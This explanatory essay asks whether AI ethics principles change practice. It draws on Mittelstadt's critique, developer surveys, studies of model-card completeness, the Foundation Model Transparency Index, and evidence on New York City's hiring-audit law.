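Most lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors work. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that AI developers shouldn't expect the same success, because medicine also has four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. A company's developers have their main duty to its shareholders. For example, applicants who are refused credit are not clients of the team that built the credit model.

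Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. Doctors revised their standards over many decades, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison.

Doctors put principles into practice through proven methods, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases. Methods for designing technology around values existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where the extra work didn't reduce anyone's profits.

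Finally, doctors are more accountable than programmers, because a negligent doctor can lose their licence, while a programmer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they mean. A lender and the applicants it refused could both sign a statement in favour of fairness but want different models. His proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police.

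The lack of a professional history in 2019 may show only that AI development was young, since medicine took more than a century to get from its first code to its present rules. Methods have also improved since 2019. The IEEE's 2021 standards and the AIOLIA project both show how to turn a value into something an auditor can test, though neither has yet shown that products improve as a result.

The most important reply is that principles were a necessary first step towards law. Mittelstadt partly anticipated this, writing that the approach could count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems use. The EU's AI Act is some evidence that principles are leading to law. Its introduction refers to the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, and its articles on transparency and human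 oversight partly overlap with them. But the EU might have passed a similar law without the principles, since it adopted the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions in 2016, before most of the lists of AI principles existed. The AI Act also doesn't oblige a lender to put applicants' interests first, so it meets Mittelstadt's condition only in part.

### Ethics washing

Critics accuse some companies of "ethics washing", which means adopting ethical principles to look responsible or put off regulation without changing what they do. Mittelstadt found a version of this charge "difficult to dismiss", because ethics initiatives had mostly produced vague principles with few specific recommendations. Mittelstadt also pointed out that a developer can sign a code with no enforceable obligations and improve its reputation without giving anything up.

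Vague principles are weak evidence for the charge, since a sincere board would probably start with something vague too. The charge is about both motives and effects. Internal messages could confirm the claim about motives, as could a company's lobbying against a law that would make its own principles binding. To test the claim about effects, researchers would have to compare what the company did before and after it adopted the principles, preferably alongside similar companies that didn't adopt any. Decisions that cost the company money, such as cancelling a profitable product or publishing an unflattering audit, would count against the charge.

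Almost no one has made such comparisons. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) describes research by Reuel and colleagues, which found that companies can look better prepared for responsible AI on paper than they are in practice. Many of the organisations valued responsible AI as a way to improve their revenue, brand or technical performance. These findings fit the charge, but a company motivated by such benefits can still act ethically.

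Some cases point the other way. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested, and Mittelstadt saw the protests as some cause for hope. But the pressure came from staff, and Mittelstadt thinks it unacceptable for the public to have to rely on employees' convictions, partly because employees who speak up often suffer for it.

### Reading a code of ethics

The best-known experiment on the subject tested whether a professional code affects decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, one of the largest associations of computing professionals.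 NC State (2018), the researchers' university, reported no significant difference between the answers of those who had reviewed the code and those who hadn't.

This is fairly good evidence that just handing people a code of ethics doesn't do much. But the experiment couldn't rule out a small effect, and it measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations, where nobody was enforcing the code. A code that developers discuss every week and their manager takes seriously might work better.

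The researchers also noticed that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews software engineering research, suggests using such stories in teaching but notes that the sample was very small. People who follow that kind of news may also care more about ethics to begin with.

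Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of studies of professional behaviour outside computing, which found that a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical conduct unless organisations enforced it and made it part of their culture. This is a correlation, and organisations that enforce their codes may well differ from others in many ways, including whom they hire.

### What development teams report

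Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. The respondents included managers, developers, testers, researchers and security specialists, and about half were in North America.

People in different jobs focused on different parts of ethics. Product managers and requirements analysts were generally more familiar with the principles and reported doing more to include them in development processes and documents. Developers described checking outputs and testing models on different populations. Security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control, and researchers concentrated on the technical side of explainability and fairness. But people varied more within each job than between jobs, so a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows.

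Baldwin and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 100 developers by Pant and colleagues. The developers knew most about privacy and data protection and had only a limited understanding of fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. They were also unsure who was responsible for ethics, and tended to pass responsibility to users or senior management. Applicants may suffer as a result, because everyone involved in refusing an application can believe that explaining the refusal is somebody else's job.

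In the 2024 survey, knowing about government initiatives, especially the EU's AI Act, was the best predictor of knowing the principles. The law may have led people to learn the principles, which would support Mittelstadt's emphasis on regulation. It is just as possible that people interested in ethics read about both.

These answers are all self-reported. Someone who writes that their team assesses risks may mean a month of testing or a short conversation, and people who care about ethics are more likely to finish a survey about it. The survey is useful for finding out who feels responsible for what, but it can't show whether the resulting systems treat people better.

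### Model cards with the difficult parts missing

Researchers can check developers' published documents for themselves. The most common is the model card, which is supposed to describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Most developers who share their models do so on the website Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026 had some kind of model card. However, a model can have a card that omits some of the information it is supposed to include.

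*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, test results and computing needs, while more than 80% had nothing on interpretability. A lender that downloads a model to read bank statements will therefore learn how much computing power the model needs, but probably not whether anyone can follow how the model reaches its output.

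*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories generated for Hugging Face models. Basic information was common, but information relevant to governance was largely missing, and developers often filled in the description field with uninformative text. Only 19 inventories included energy consumption.

Popular models may be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the cards of 18 popular models and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. But these cards were more than twice as long as the typical card for a popular model, so the result may overstate how common such sections are.

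Developers may write cards mainly to get people to use their models, which would explain the gaps. People who want to run a model need to know its hardware requirements and will give up without them, but few will abandon a download because the limitations section is blank. None of these studies tested that explanation. They also measured whether a section existed, not whether it was accurate, so a complete card could still be wrong.

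### A public score

Ranking companies might push them to disclose information they wouldn't otherwise volunteer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 items, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. The Index covers what companies publish about how they make and distribute their models, but it doesn't assess explanations of a model's individual decisions.

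| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 edition is the best evidence that an outside score can change what companies do. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed previously unpublished information on 16.6 items each, on average. Some set up internal procedures for answering. It helped that the disclosures took little effort. In several cases, a company only had to state that it didn't use human labour to create its training data.

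The 17-point drop in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers had replaced many of the items, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, acknowledges that they set a higher standard for several. They also added new companies, and had to gather information themselves on six that didn't submit reports. So the drop doesn't mean that companies became that much more secretive, though some certainly withdrew information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

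IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

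### New York's hiring law

A law can combine publicity with penalties. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

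The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply with it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

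In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the score the most weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check. Some of the other employers may not have used such software at all, and some may have sent their notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody can tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

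Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, but publishing a bad ratio could lead to a discrimination case that costs far more. Published audits therefore probably show better results than unpublished ones.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. About half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some audits tested the software with invented data, including applicant scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how the tool had worked at any one employer. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed", but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one.

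Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, all of them women. If it rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women, and if it selected them all, 60 of 120. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for each group separately. If the applicants with missing information resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

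Enforcement was weak as well. The city relied on complaints, but job seekers could rarely know they had grounds for one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the system "ineffective". The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

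The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. In a warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Nobody yet knows whether the hiring law has reduced discrimination.

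### Owners, tests, checkers and costs

These measures differ in whether somebody in particular is responsible, whether anyone can fail, whether an outsider checks, and what failure costs.

| Measure | Named owner | Test that can fail | Outside checker | Cost of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM's code, in the experiment | No | No | No | None | No detectable change in answers |
| Model cards | Whoever uploads the model | Barely | No | None | Nearly universal among popular models, but incomplete |
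| Transparency Index | The company | Yes | Yes | A poor ranking | New disclosures in 2024, some later withdrawn |
| New York's law, to mid-2025 | The employer, if it decides the law applies | Only for failing to audit, publish or notify | Weak | Fines on paper | 116 audits found by late 2024 |

The Index's researchers could not fine companies, but they read every company's disclosures and published the scores, and companies responded. New York could fine employers but seldom checked whether they complied. This suggests that a penalty does little unless somebody competent is checking. However, the Index also asked for much less, since companies could choose what to reveal, while New York required employers to publish possible evidence of discrimination.

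The four cases differ in too many ways to establish which factor matters most. A regulator could learn more from an experiment. New York, for instance, could ask a randomly chosen half of its large employers which hiring tools they use and how, then count a year later how many employers in each half had published a proper audit.

There is also little evidence about the frameworks that companies adopt most readily. When NIST published its voluntary framework in 2023, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. No such evaluation seems to have appeared. Even if a vendor does follow the framework, that may give a lender no reason to expect a better product.

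The lender in the running example has given each of its five requirements an owner and a test. But its head of modelling checks the reasons in its refusal letters, and nothing happens if too many are wrong. The board could have an outside auditor pick the 200 letters each month, and suspend automated refusals whenever fewer than 198 give reasons that match the model. It would need to agree to this in advance, because a suspension would be expensive and someone would surely ask for an exception.
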